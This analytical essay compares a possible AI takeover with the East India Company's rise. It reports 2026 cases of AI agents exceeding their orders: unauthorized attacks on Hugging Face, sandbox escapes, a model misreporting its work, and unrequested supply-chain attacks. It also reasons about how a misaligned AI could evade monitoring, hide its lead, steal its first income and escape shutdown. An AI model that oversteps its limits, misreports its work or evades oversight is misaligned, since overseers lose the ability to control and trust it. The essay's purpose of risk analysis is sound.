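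However, the Company's record counts against part of the argument. It depended completely on the labour of Indian peasants, whose harvests provided most of its revenue, but this did little to protect them. By the estimate Nogues-Marco cites, the famine of 1769–70 killed about 10 million people in Bengal, nearly a third of the population, and the Company continued to demand land revenue. Mughal emperors had sometimes cancelled taxes during famines. A ruler who needs people's work needs enough of them to survive, but they get decent treatment through the power to withhold that work, and peasants with no savings and nowhere else to go hardly have that power.

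This weakens the general argument as history, though it may strengthen it as a warning. If being needed was never enough to secure influence, people who want to keep theirs will have to rely on votes, courts and property, and have them in place early. Norway was a democracy with a working state before it found oil, and it remained one afterwards. Several Gulf monarchies found oil before they had meaningful parliaments, and their rulers have shared much of the money but little of the power. A country that started taxing AI profits now would at least begin with its existing institutions.

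### Taking people out of the decisions

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also models what happens when human work stops being necessary. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its power. In the model, production requires both hardware, which does physical things, and software, which supplies the instructions. Human minds and computers supply the software, and the results depend on whether computers can do all of that work or only some of it.

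If some of the thinking always needs a person, people limit output however many machines there are. For example, if a project takes 100 days and people spend five of them making decisions, even infinitely fast machines could make it at most twenty times as fast. If machines can make the decisions too, the limit disappears, and output grows as fast as people or AIs can add computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner suggest annual growth could then approach 20 to 30 per cent, compared with 1.75 per cent historically.

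They conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, since managing, governing and commanding armies are also work that somebody has to do. They expect competition to push people into handing it over. The risk then depends on four probabilities:

*p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄*

Here *p₁* is the chance that somebody builds an AI able to do every job better than people can, and *p₂* the chance that such an AI takes over. The chance that it is misaligned from the start is *p₃*, and *p₄* is the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them when they turn out to be mistaken. If each is a half, the risk is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that such numbers are rough guesses, but because *p₂* multiplies everything else, halving the chance of a takeover halves the risk, whatever the AI's goals are.

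Their argument for a high *p₂* has a gap. They describe a takeover that people can no longer interfere with, but the growth model requires only that people stop making routine decisions. A shareholder who never chooses a supplier can still fire the manager, and vetoing one decision in ten thousand hardly slows a firm down. Fast growth is therefore compatible with human control, as long as the veto still works.

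Whether an off switch works as a check on an AI depends on how much harm using it would do. Growiec and Prettner consider a world in which an AI has replaced the machines people understood with ones that only it can run, and then stops working. People have to rebuild what they can by hand, possibly amid violence, and perhaps not all of them survive. Anyone thinking of switching off such an AI would face the same prospect. Parliament was reluctant to close the East India Company in 1773 for a similar reason, though the harm it feared was much milder.

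### Whether the trade would go on

People who expect AI to dominate the economy disagree about whether it would keep trading with humans. Besiroglu told Patel that it would be much more efficient for AIs to use existing supply chains and markets than to "set up shop on some island". Erdil added that the smallest economy an AI could survive on differs from the most efficient one. An AI might be able to survive without people and still earn more by trading with them.

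This seems right for the early years, and *AI 2027* has the robots trading for the same reason. The disagreement is about what happens later. Economists can fairly answer that a trader who is better at everything still gains from trade, just as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary. But the gain from trade can be smaller than the cost of staying alive. Suppose a person's work is worth $1 a day to AIs, and the land, water and electricity that support him could earn them $50 a day. He can live well by renting out the land if he owns it, but otherwise nobody gains by feeding him.

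Property is therefore more important than wages here, and the question becomes whether AIs would respect it. Erdil's view that a rich AI would gain little by seizing it, much as the United States would gain little by invading Guatemala, comes down to a comparison. An AI gains by seizing people's property when

*s > c*

where *s* is what the property is worth and *c* is what seizing it would cost, both as shares of the AI's own wealth. If people own 1 per cent as much as the AI and taking it would cost 2 per cent, the AI leaves them alone. But as it grows, both numbers shrink. If *s* falls to 0.1 per cent and *c* to 0.01 per cent, it gains by taking everything.

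Erdil's argument depends on AIs still doing serious damage to their own rules if they break faith with people. Patel replied that many AIs would be copies of the same system and might find it much easier to cooperate with each other than with humans, in which case they could break faith with people and still trust one another. Erdil doubted that AIs would act as a group at all, and asked why young people don't band together against everyone else. That is a reasonable point about a market full of rival AIs, but it is less reassuring if one developer's model runs most of the economy.

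The Company's conquests support both of them. In 1859, just after its rule ended, states with Indian rulers still covered 1.5 million square kilometres and held 48 million people, a quarter of the population, although the British could have taken any of them. Often it was cheaper to leave a prince in place, as Erdil would predict. But the princes had given up their independence. Awadh had paid the Company for protection for decades, and the Company annexed it anyway in 1856.

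Continued trade is also weak evidence that both sides benefit. After 1765, Bengal's weavers went on selling cloth to the Company, which paid them with their own province's taxes. Patel said of the Opium Wars that accepting Britain's terms was better for China than fighting on, but worse than never having dealt with Britain at all. The Company had a large interest in the opium trade, which rose from 4 per cent of its Indian revenue in 1787–88 to 22 per cent in 1857–58. Even if people became richer in an economy run by AIs, as Besiroglu thinks possible, they would depend on the AIs' terms.

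### Copying the AI's methods

People could avoid depending on anyone's goodwill if they never fell behind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines a world in which a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could expect to keep their share. She divided them into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. Since nothing distinguishes the AI from any of the groups, it and each group should end up with about 1 per cent of the future.

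The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano (2019) similarly assumed that for any method a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, an equally rich group of people has a comparable one. People wouldn't have to think of the method themselves, because they could tell their own AIs to make money and keep the owners in control of it.

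The argument is sensitive to small failures. If the misaligned AI doubles its resources every year while people's resources grow by only 80 per cent, because people spend more or trust their AIs with less, the AI catches up with all of them combined in about 44 years. If people's resources grow by 50 per cent, it takes 16 years.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a regular critic of his proposals, gave reasons to expect a gap. People make mistakes about what they want, and an AI that defers to them will repeat those mistakes. They may not understand a subtle plan well enough to approve it. They also care less about the distant future than a patient AI might. Christiano thought the last point would give misaligned AIs only a one-time advantage. He was more worried that some people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which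 is roughly what Bengal's bankers did.

India's rulers had copied most of the Company's military methods by the 1770s, and together they had begun with far more land and revenue than the Company. But Taylor's argument holds only if the groups are equally effective and are not turned against one another, and several of the Company's rivals fought on its side at times.

An AI also has no body, so it could threaten everyone with a disease, and no group of people could make the same threat back. Christiano's assumption would then hold only if people's AIs were good enough at defence to make the threat useless.

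The 99 per cent would also have to be the right kind of property. Much of the world's wealth is in houses, which can't be used to design chips or build robots. An AI that holds its 1 per cent in chips and factories could grow quickly, while homeowners would first have to sell or mortgage their houses to buy machines, when everybody else wanted them too.

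## An AI inside a company that people already fund

An AI that stayed inside its developer would not need to acquire 1 per cent of the world's property first. OpenAI and Anthropic already have legal identities, bank accounts, chips and investors who trust them. A misaligned AI working for one of them might use all of this without borrowing money in its own name.

In the comparison with the East India Company, the developer then takes the place of the Company, and the AI takes the place of the officers the Company sent to India. The bankers of Benares lent to the Company, so they never had to trust Richard Wellesley personally, even though he spent the money on wars. An AI in his position would have to worry about its employer but hardly at all about its employer's lenders.

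Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives an agent a task, and the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and often wants something slightly different. The Company's problem was severe because its agents were months away by sea and commanded an army.

### Robert Clive and his employers

Clive went to Madras in 1744 as a junior clerk on £5 a year. The Company could pay so little because it let its employees trade on their own account within Asia, while it kept most of the trade with Europe for itself. The economic historian Santhi Hejeebu has argued that this arrangement gave the directors power over employees they could not watch, because anyone they dismissed lost his private trade along with his salary.

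Suppose an officer makes £1,000 a year from private trade and expects to do so for fifteen more years. Dismissal would cost him about £15,000, ignoring interest. If the directors discover one bribe in three and dismiss the officer who took it, taking a bribe costs him £5,000 on average, so he will turn down a bribe of £3,000 and accept one of £10,000.

After the victory at Plassey in 1757, the bribes became far larger. The new nawab, Mir Jafar, gave Clive £234,000, nearly 47,000 years' pay at Clive's starting salary. Two years later he added an income of about £27,000 a year from the land dues that the Company owed the nawab for the district around Calcutta, so the Company had to pay this money to its own employee. A House of Commons committee later counted gifts of about £2.2 million to the Company's employees and forces in Bengal in the decade after Plassey, excluding Clive's yearly income.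 Employees who could go home that rich had little reason to fear dismissal.

The directors complained repeatedly, and in 1764 they ordered their employees to stop trading privately inside Bengal and to sign agreements not to accept large presents from Indian rulers. The agreements reached Calcutta in January 1765, but the council there did not sign them. Mir Jafar died a few weeks later, and the councillors took nearly £140,000 in presents when they recognized his son as nawab.

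Clive came back as governor that May and made them sign. He then set up a society that gave senior officers, including himself, a monopoly on the salt trade, and the directors had to order an end to that as well. In 1766 they wrote that the fortunes made in Bengal's inland trade came from "the most tyrannic and oppressive conduct". The society did not wind up its business until 1768.

Clive also gained power over the people who were supposed to control him. Anyone with £500 of Company stock could vote at shareholders' meetings and help choose the directors. In 1763 Clive spent roughly £100,000 on stock and divided it among friends who would vote against his main enemy on the board. His side lost, and the directors stopped paying his income from Bengal. Then news arrived of the war with Mir Qasim, and frightened shareholders wanted Clive back in India. He agreed to go on condition that his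 enemy lost control of the board, and he got his income restored for ten years.

Clive's employers had weaker reasons to stop him than their letters suggest, because they wanted Bengal's taxes more than they wanted obedient officers. In 1765 he obtained the diwani of Bengal before his employers in London could give an opinion on it. He had already written home to tell his agents to buy Company stock. When the news arrived, the share price rose steeply, and in 1766 and 1767 the shareholders voted themselves higher dividends against the directors' advice.

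Wars went much the same way. In the late 1760s the directors warned their officers in Bengal that one conquest beyond its borders would lead to another. By then the Company's government in Madras was fighting Mysore. In 1775 the government in Bombay made a treaty with a claimant to the office of Peshwa, who promised it land, and went to war for him without the required permission from Calcutta. Calcutta cancelled the treaty, but then a letter arrived from the directors in London approving it, because they wanted the land. The fighting went on until 1782 and cost far more than Bombay had expected.

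From 1786 Lord Cornwallis raised the officials' salaries and banned most of them from private trade. This greatly reduced corruption but did little to stop conquest. Wellesley worked hard to keep his officials honest, and London still had to replace him because of his wars. An agent that refuses every bribe may still exceed its orders, so a developer can't conclude that its AI is under control just because it never steals.

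### AI agents that exceeded their orders

The nearest modern equivalent to Bombay's war is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform without authorization during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

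These are cases of overreach, and none involves an AI collecting money for itself. They are evidence that agents inside a well-funded developer do things it has forbidden, but weak evidence that any agent has a long-term plan.

A developer can watch its agents far more closely than the directors could watch Clive, but the agents also act much faster. After the incidents, OpenAI installed software meant to flag abnormal behaviour within 15 minutes. An agent that takes a step every two seconds takes 450 steps in that time, and 500 such agents take 225,000. If the Calcutta council made one important decision a week, it made about fifty during a year's wait for London's reply. An AI may therefore take more actions between checks than Clive did.

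The developer has advantages that the directors lacked. It can stop all its agents at once, and it can read a record of what they did, provided that the record is complete. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

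The directors had a similar difficulty, since most of what they knew about Bengal came from letters written by the officers they supervised. AI developers may be moving towards this position. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, Anthropic claimed in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer ships about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

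Both numbers come from Anthropic, and neither measures how much of the research Claude does. A person may still choose the project, read the code and decide whether to accept it, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. But an engineer who accepts eight times as much code in a day has less time to check each piece. If that code includes the monitoring software, the supervisors rely on software the AI wrote for their information about it.

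*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the commentator thezvi, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. On this reading, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. An AI with hidden goals would then be very well placed to pursue them, because it would be working on its own successors with the company's funding.

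### How much money the developers have

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American AI developers, have raised far more than any AI could plausibly raise by itself. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, the first step towards selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $10 billion |
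| Adjusted operating result, same months | profit of about $1.8 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Recent fundraising | share sale of about $100 billion planned for November | $122 billion in March, $11 billion to $15 billion in November |
| Valuation in November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion, by some investors' estimates | $1.25 trillion, the price in the November round |

These quarterly figures are all unaudited. Anthropic's come from press reports that thezvi cites, and the profit is an estimate based on a reported margin of 11 per cent. OpenAI's come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites the broadcaster CNBC, and its loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. OpenAI's growth rate is also uncertain. Interfax-Ukraine reports that its revenue grew about 50 per cent over the previous quarter, whereas its finance chief,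 Sarah Friar, said on television that its business had grown 70 per cent, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026).

Run-rate revenue needs even more caution, because it extrapolates a recent period's sales to a full year. Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026) forecasts that Anthropic's run-rate revenue will pass $100 billion by the end of 2026, up from $65 billion in July. Anthropic actually received about $35 billion in the year to September.

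American rules require audited yearly accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so Anthropic's half-year results are more reliable than a leak but less reliable than its results for 2025. They include a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

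Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt, which it repays after its other debts, at around 8.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the AI that borrowed without security had to pay 50 per cent interest. An AI that persuaded Anthropic to spend money on something would get that money on the terms that investors and lenders give Anthropic.

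Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. The GlobalData analyst Murthy Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, counts nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum payments for computing and about $321 billion in leases that have not yet begun. Thezvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Grandhi's figures add up to $587 billion, or about $59 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, which is slightly less than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. With no sales, Anthropic's cash would cover those payments for just over two years.

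Some of the company's suppliers have several reasons not to refuse it. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it is also an investor, a lender and a customer, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off, as the British government would have by ruining the East India Company after borrowing its capital.

### Whether investors restrain developers or hurry them

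Investors have some selfish reasons to want safe AI. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats agents that go wrong as an ordinary business risk that can lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation, higher security costs and loss of customers' trust. A developer that expects to need more money has to take this risk seriously.

Anthropic has given up some revenue for such reasons. It estimates that customers who broke its policies brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue between January and September 2026. On sales of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It cut these customers off in August, after taking their money for seven months.

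This discipline weakens as the harm gets larger. A shareholder can lose no more than he invested, so he loses the same amount whether a disaster only bankrupts the developer or also costs the public a trillion dollars. Thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Prices are therefore a poor warning of a takeover, because an investor who foresaw one would never collect. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to society", and investors still expect to pay a record sum for the shares.

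The pressure to release new models is easier to measure. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models it had released in the previous six months, according to Grandhi. Many customers have no long-term contract and can move to a better model. A developer that released nothing for half a year while its rivals kept releasing models might lose much of its income and still have to pay for its computers.

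Anthropic has tried to shield its directors from shareholders. An independent trust will elect a majority of the board, and a single share owned by the seven founders will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The company's legal form obliges it to weigh the public's interest against its owners' profit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone, only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year, so an outsider could not replace the whole board at once.

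Nobody could take over such a company by buying shares before a meeting, as Clive's friends tried to do. This route would also be closed to an AI that had made money and found nominees to hold stock for it.

The arrangement gives shareholders less power over the company without reducing its need for money. The Dutch East India Company had the same problem after it took away its shareholders' right to withdraw. Before the filing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued that a public listing would probably force Anthropic either to choose between its mission and its shareholders or to adopt unequal voting rights. Anthropic adopted unequal voting rights, but thezvi still thinks it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That policy would make sense for a firm whose customers can leave, whoever holds the votes.

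The East India Company's history is a warning that investors with votes may not use them to restrain a company. Its shareholders used theirs to raise the dividend and send Clive back to Bengal, and became interested in restraint mainly after the Company ran short of cash.

### What the pauses of 2026 reveal about investors

OpenAI did pause some of its work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI. In September, after the incident with the configuration error, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

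OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the scope of its tasks without asking and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic launched a competing model the same day.

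So a developer that depends heavily on investors can delay a product, though the delay does it some harm. Investors also kept funding OpenAI, which received $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47 per cent above its March valuation. It had wanted $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, but Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the smaller target to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure and does not link it to the pauses.

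The rest of the market supports that explanation. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that enthusiasm for AI companies cooled over the same month, and that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That is a fall of about a quarter, while OpenAI's valuation was about a tenth below what it had asked for. The comparison is crude because investors actually paid OpenAI's price, while Anthropic's was an estimate for a sale that had not happened, but it gives no sign that investors singled out OpenAI for pausing.

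It is also not evidence that investors wanted the pauses. Jain's explanation was about safety and did not mention investors. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI that same week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also put off a public listing beyond 2026, saying the company had to focus on safety. Safety may be the whole reason, but a company losing nearly $11 billion a quarter in a falling market might have waited anyway.

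The September pause lasted less than a month, and OpenAI plans to train the shelved model further. Nobody has seen what investors do when a developer stops for a year. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI raised $15 billion in the completed November round. At its recent rate of loss, that would last about four months, so OpenAI may soon have to ask investors for more money.

The pauses are also poor evidence of how developers would respond to a patient AI. OpenAI paused because it caught its models misbehaving, and Clive's employers found out about his fortune because it was too big to hide. An AI that followed its instructions, wrote good code and reported its work accurately would give a developer no reason to pause, and investors would have good reason to pay for more of it.

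### Technology firms as new East India Companies

Several writers already compare technology firms with the Company, but they worry about the people who run the firms. The political scientist Allison Stanger argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025 that technology firms, and AI companies in particular, are repeating colonization at a faster pace. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she compares the Company's slow absorption of India with the rapid spread through American government of DOGE, the cost-cutting office set up under President Trump. She expects private firms to capture information systems, turn critical infrastructure into a weapon and use cryptocurrency to move money beyond public control. She thinks that without intervention, democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

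William Dalrymple, whose work on the Company's credit underlies much of the finance explanation, made a related argument in the New York Times in August 2026. According to Common Dreams, he emphasizes how the Company bought influence at home. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its shares, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. He compares this with the technology industry's spending on American politicians, and mentions that in 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit.

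Firms can also serve a state instead of escaping it. In The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech*, the researcher Kyle Chan says that technology giants look autonomous but are increasingly instruments of state power, as the East India Company was. The chip maker Nvidia had to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from China for permission to sell there, which resembles the Company's yearly payments to the British government.

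Dalrymple concedes that technology firms have no armies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, adds that they also lack the Company's economic weight, but argues that their global cultural and political influence may be greater. It assumes the Company controlled half of global trade, which is hard to believe. The Lowy Institute's figure of half of Britain's trade is more likely.

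Clive could present London with a conquest because he had soldiers on the spot, but a developer's AI has no comparable force. It could copy itself, attack computer systems or give bad advice, but to hold territory it would need people or robots to obey it. An AI in this position would probably do better to make its employer richer and more influential and wait, as long as it expected to have a say in how the employer used its power. The political influence that worries Dalrymple would then be useful to the AI too, and the developer's lobbyists would have acquired it in good faith.

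Neither Stanger nor Dalrymple writes about misaligned AI, and their remedies address a different problem. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations" if they have the nerve. The British state did so in 1858, when the Company's army and most of its officials in India passed into the service of the Crown, largely keeping their old habits. A government that took over an AI developer would likewise acquire its AI, and would have to determine the AI's goals for itself.

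## When superior capability makes finance unnecessary

A government with a far more capable AI than its rivals might not need to outspend them, and the AI might not need to either. The capital-mobilization model explains contests between near equals, such as the East India Company and the Marathas around 1800, but it fails when one side is so much more effective that its rival can't close the gap by spending more.

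The simple contest formula from the Indian wars, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, needs one more term to cover this:

*Chance of winning = k × own spending ÷ (k × own spending + rival's spending)*

Here *k* is how many times more fighting strength a side gets for its money than its rival does. A side that spends a tenth as much as its rival has about a 9 per cent chance of winning if *k* is 1, 23 per cent if *k* is 3, and 91 per cent if *k* is 100. In the last case, the rival could double its spending and still lose five times out of six.

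### China's defeat in 1842

In the 1830s British merchants were smuggling large amounts of Indian opium into China, much of it from the Company's monopoly. In 1839 Lin Zexu, the emperor's commissioner at Canton, confiscated the merchants' stocks and destroyed them. Britain went to war for compensation and better terms of trade, and the First Opium War lasted until August 1842.

One clash showed the gap in capability between the two sides before Britain had declared war. In November 1839, two British sailing frigates with a total of 46 guns fought 29 Chinese vessels near Canton. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*, the British had one man wounded and the Chinese had at least 15 killed. The main British fleet arrived in June 1840 with 48 ships, including 16 warships and four armed steamers, and about 4,000 fighting men. Reinforcements later brought the force to about 12,000.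 Estimates of the armies of China's ruling Qing dynasty range from about 100,000 to over 200,000 men, spread along a very long coast.

Steamships helped the British use their few men where they were most useful. The best known was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that belonged to the East India Company. It needed only six feet of water when fully loaded, so it could enter rivers and shallow bays. In its first battle, in January 1841, it landed about 600 Indian soldiers, bombarded the forts and blew up a war junk with a rocket. The battle took an hour and killed perhaps 500 Chinese, while the British had 38 wounded. Steamers could also move against wind and tide, and they towed the big sailing warships within range of coastal forts.

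British frigates had beaten Chinese junks in 1839 without any steamers, so steam probably mattered more for reach than for firepower. In July 1842 the British went up the Yangtze and attacked Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to the north. About 7,000 British and Indian troops faced a garrison of close to 3,000. The British had far fewer men in the war as a whole but outnumbered the Qing at this critical point. After the British reached Nanjing, Qing officials gave in because they realized the British could cut trade between north and south China.

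A report to the British government in 1847 put British combat losses at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. That is about 35 to 38 Chinese casualties for each British one, though the Chinese figure is a guess by the winning side.

The war was also cheap. The peace treaty opened five ports, gave Britain Hong Kong and required China to pay 20 million silver dollars, including 12 million for Britain's war costs, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty*. The instalments Britain recorded in 1843 imply a total of 21 million. At the British Treasury's exchange rate, the 12 million came to £2.6 million. The Treasury's accounts from 1843 seem to put the cost higher, at about £4.2 million, with some of the Company's expenses still to come. Even so, the war cost less than the Company spent on its army in India in one year around 1800.

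China was also short of money, which could support the finance explanation, but it could probably have matched Britain's spending on the war. *Taiping-era War Finance in Qing China* (Rawski and Rawski 2023) reports that the central treasury's silver averaged nearly 50 million taels in the eighteenth-century years for which it has figures, and had fallen to 9.9 million by 1842, or only £3 million at about 3.3 taels to the pound. But the Qing land tax still brought in over 20 million taels a year, or about £6 million. Even so, it is hard to see what the money would have bought in time. Lin did buy a large foreign merchant ship, the *Cambridge*, and arm it, but the British captured it in February 1841 and blew it up.

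The Qing dynasty's next big war, against the Taiping rebels, is better evidence because the dynasty won it with less money. When the rebellion broke out in 1850, the treasury held 1.87 million taels. The rebels occupied Nanjing for over a decade. Land tax receipts fell below 6 million taels in 1861. The government paid its soldiers and officials with debased coins and paper notes with no silver backing. Most historians consider this policy a failure, but Rawski and Rawski argue that it staved off fiscal collapse and gave the provinces time to raise the armies that beat the rebels. They estimate that the new money, at face value, added only about 3 per cent to the currency in circulation, so they don't blame it for most of the wartime inflation.

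If they are right, the capital-mobilization model explains China's war against the Taiping much better than its war against Britain. The Taiping had no technological lead comparable to Britain's, so it mattered that the Qing could keep funding the war. Britain won before the ability to fund a long war could affect the outcome.

### What the British lead did not cover

Garrett (1998), in *Weapons of the China Wars*, considers better weapons only one of several reasons for Britain's advantage. He notes that many Chinese soldiers fought to the death, but their commanders had no idea of training them to act together. A British naval officer thought they would equal or surpass the East India Company's Indian troops if English officers drilled them. The Qing had fought few serious wars since about 1760, and their army was out of practice.

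The lead in weapons also depended on the weather. On 30 May 1841 villagers with spears, hoes and a few matchlock guns surrounded a detachment of Indian troops at Sanyuanli, near Canton, during a rainstorm. The soldiers' flintlock muskets misfired in the wet, and the villagers killed one man and wounded 15 before help arrived.

Disease killed far more of the British force than the Chinese did, and better ships gave no protection against it. British hospitals recorded 448 deaths between July and December 1840 alone, more than six times as many men as the Chinese killed in the whole war.

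Britain also demanded much less than the Company took in India. It wanted ports, an island, money and lower trade barriers, and 12,000 men could force an emperor to grant these. They could not have collected his taxes or governed his provinces. In India the Company did both, with a much larger army that it paid for partly by borrowing. So a large military lead can replace finance in winning a war, but to rule afterwards the winner needs either a great deal of money or the existing government's cooperation.

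Earlier spending had also helped produce the lead, as in Hoffman's tournament model. British taxes and loans had paid for the navy over several generations, and the Company had paid for most of the iron steamers. An AI's lead might similarly come from its developer's spending on training.

### How far ahead an AI would have to be

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a small force has to be to beat a large one. When everyone on each side can shoot at everyone on the other, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more men. To match 100,000 soldiers in a single battle, 12,000 soldiers would each have to be about 69 times as effective as an enemy soldier. If the enemy sits in 20 separate garrisons of 5,000 and the small force attacks them one at a time, its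 soldiers need to be only about three and a half times as effective.

The British could fight China's forces one part at a time because they controlled the water. An AI could likewise take over with a much smaller lead if its opponents did not combine, so Patel's worry about an AI playing people off against each other is relevant even to a takeover by superior capability.

The lead also has to be in something that decides the contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would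 not have to fear them, perhaps because its AI could locate every hidden submarine and missile launcher, or its defences could stop whatever the enemy launched.

They are writing about a state that controls its AI. A misaligned AI would have no cities to lose, so the threat of retaliation might deter it less, but its opponents could switch it off. The British fleet brought 3,000 tons of its own coal to China, but an AI would start out running on its opponents' electricity, in buildings they own. Until it passed the independence threshold, even a very large lead in weapons design would be useless unless the AI could stop people from switching it off. To do that, it would have to hide its lead, win over the people in charge of the computers, or already be running somewhere its opponents could not find.

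Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They think this threat already exists and could be a stable form of deterrence. But deterrence requires rivals to notice the project in time, and it works by influencing the people who run the project. A misaligned AI that had deceived its own developer would also give outsiders little to notice.

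The capability gap that a lead of a few months creates depends on how fast models are improving. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of software task models complete reliably, which METR measures by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has a model that can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as theirs can, and a developer a year ahead has one that can handle tasks about seven times as long. Nobody knows how task length converts into power over opponents, but judging by these figures, a lead of a few months could matter against disorganized opponents and would probably not be enough against opponents who acted together with models of their own.

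### Stealing the first income

An AI with a smaller lead might still use it to get the money, equipment and cooperation that borrowers obtain through credit. Theft is the most direct way. An AI that could steal its first large sum would not have to find an honest business or persuade a lender.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a simulated pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without being asked, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install. It did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

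OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the result is better evidence of the model's abilities than of what a customer could do with it. The targets were also simulated, and stealing money takes more than breaking into a computer. In 2026, AI agents did reach real outside systems without permission, including Hugging Face's.

A success rate of 29 per cent would be enough for a thief who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 97 per cent. But even failed attempts can leave traces. If defenders can trace one attempt in five to its source, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding the thief within the same ten attempts. An AI's record against undefended targets is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether it could live by theft, which also depends on how often defenders trace it and how easily it can start again from somewhere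 else.

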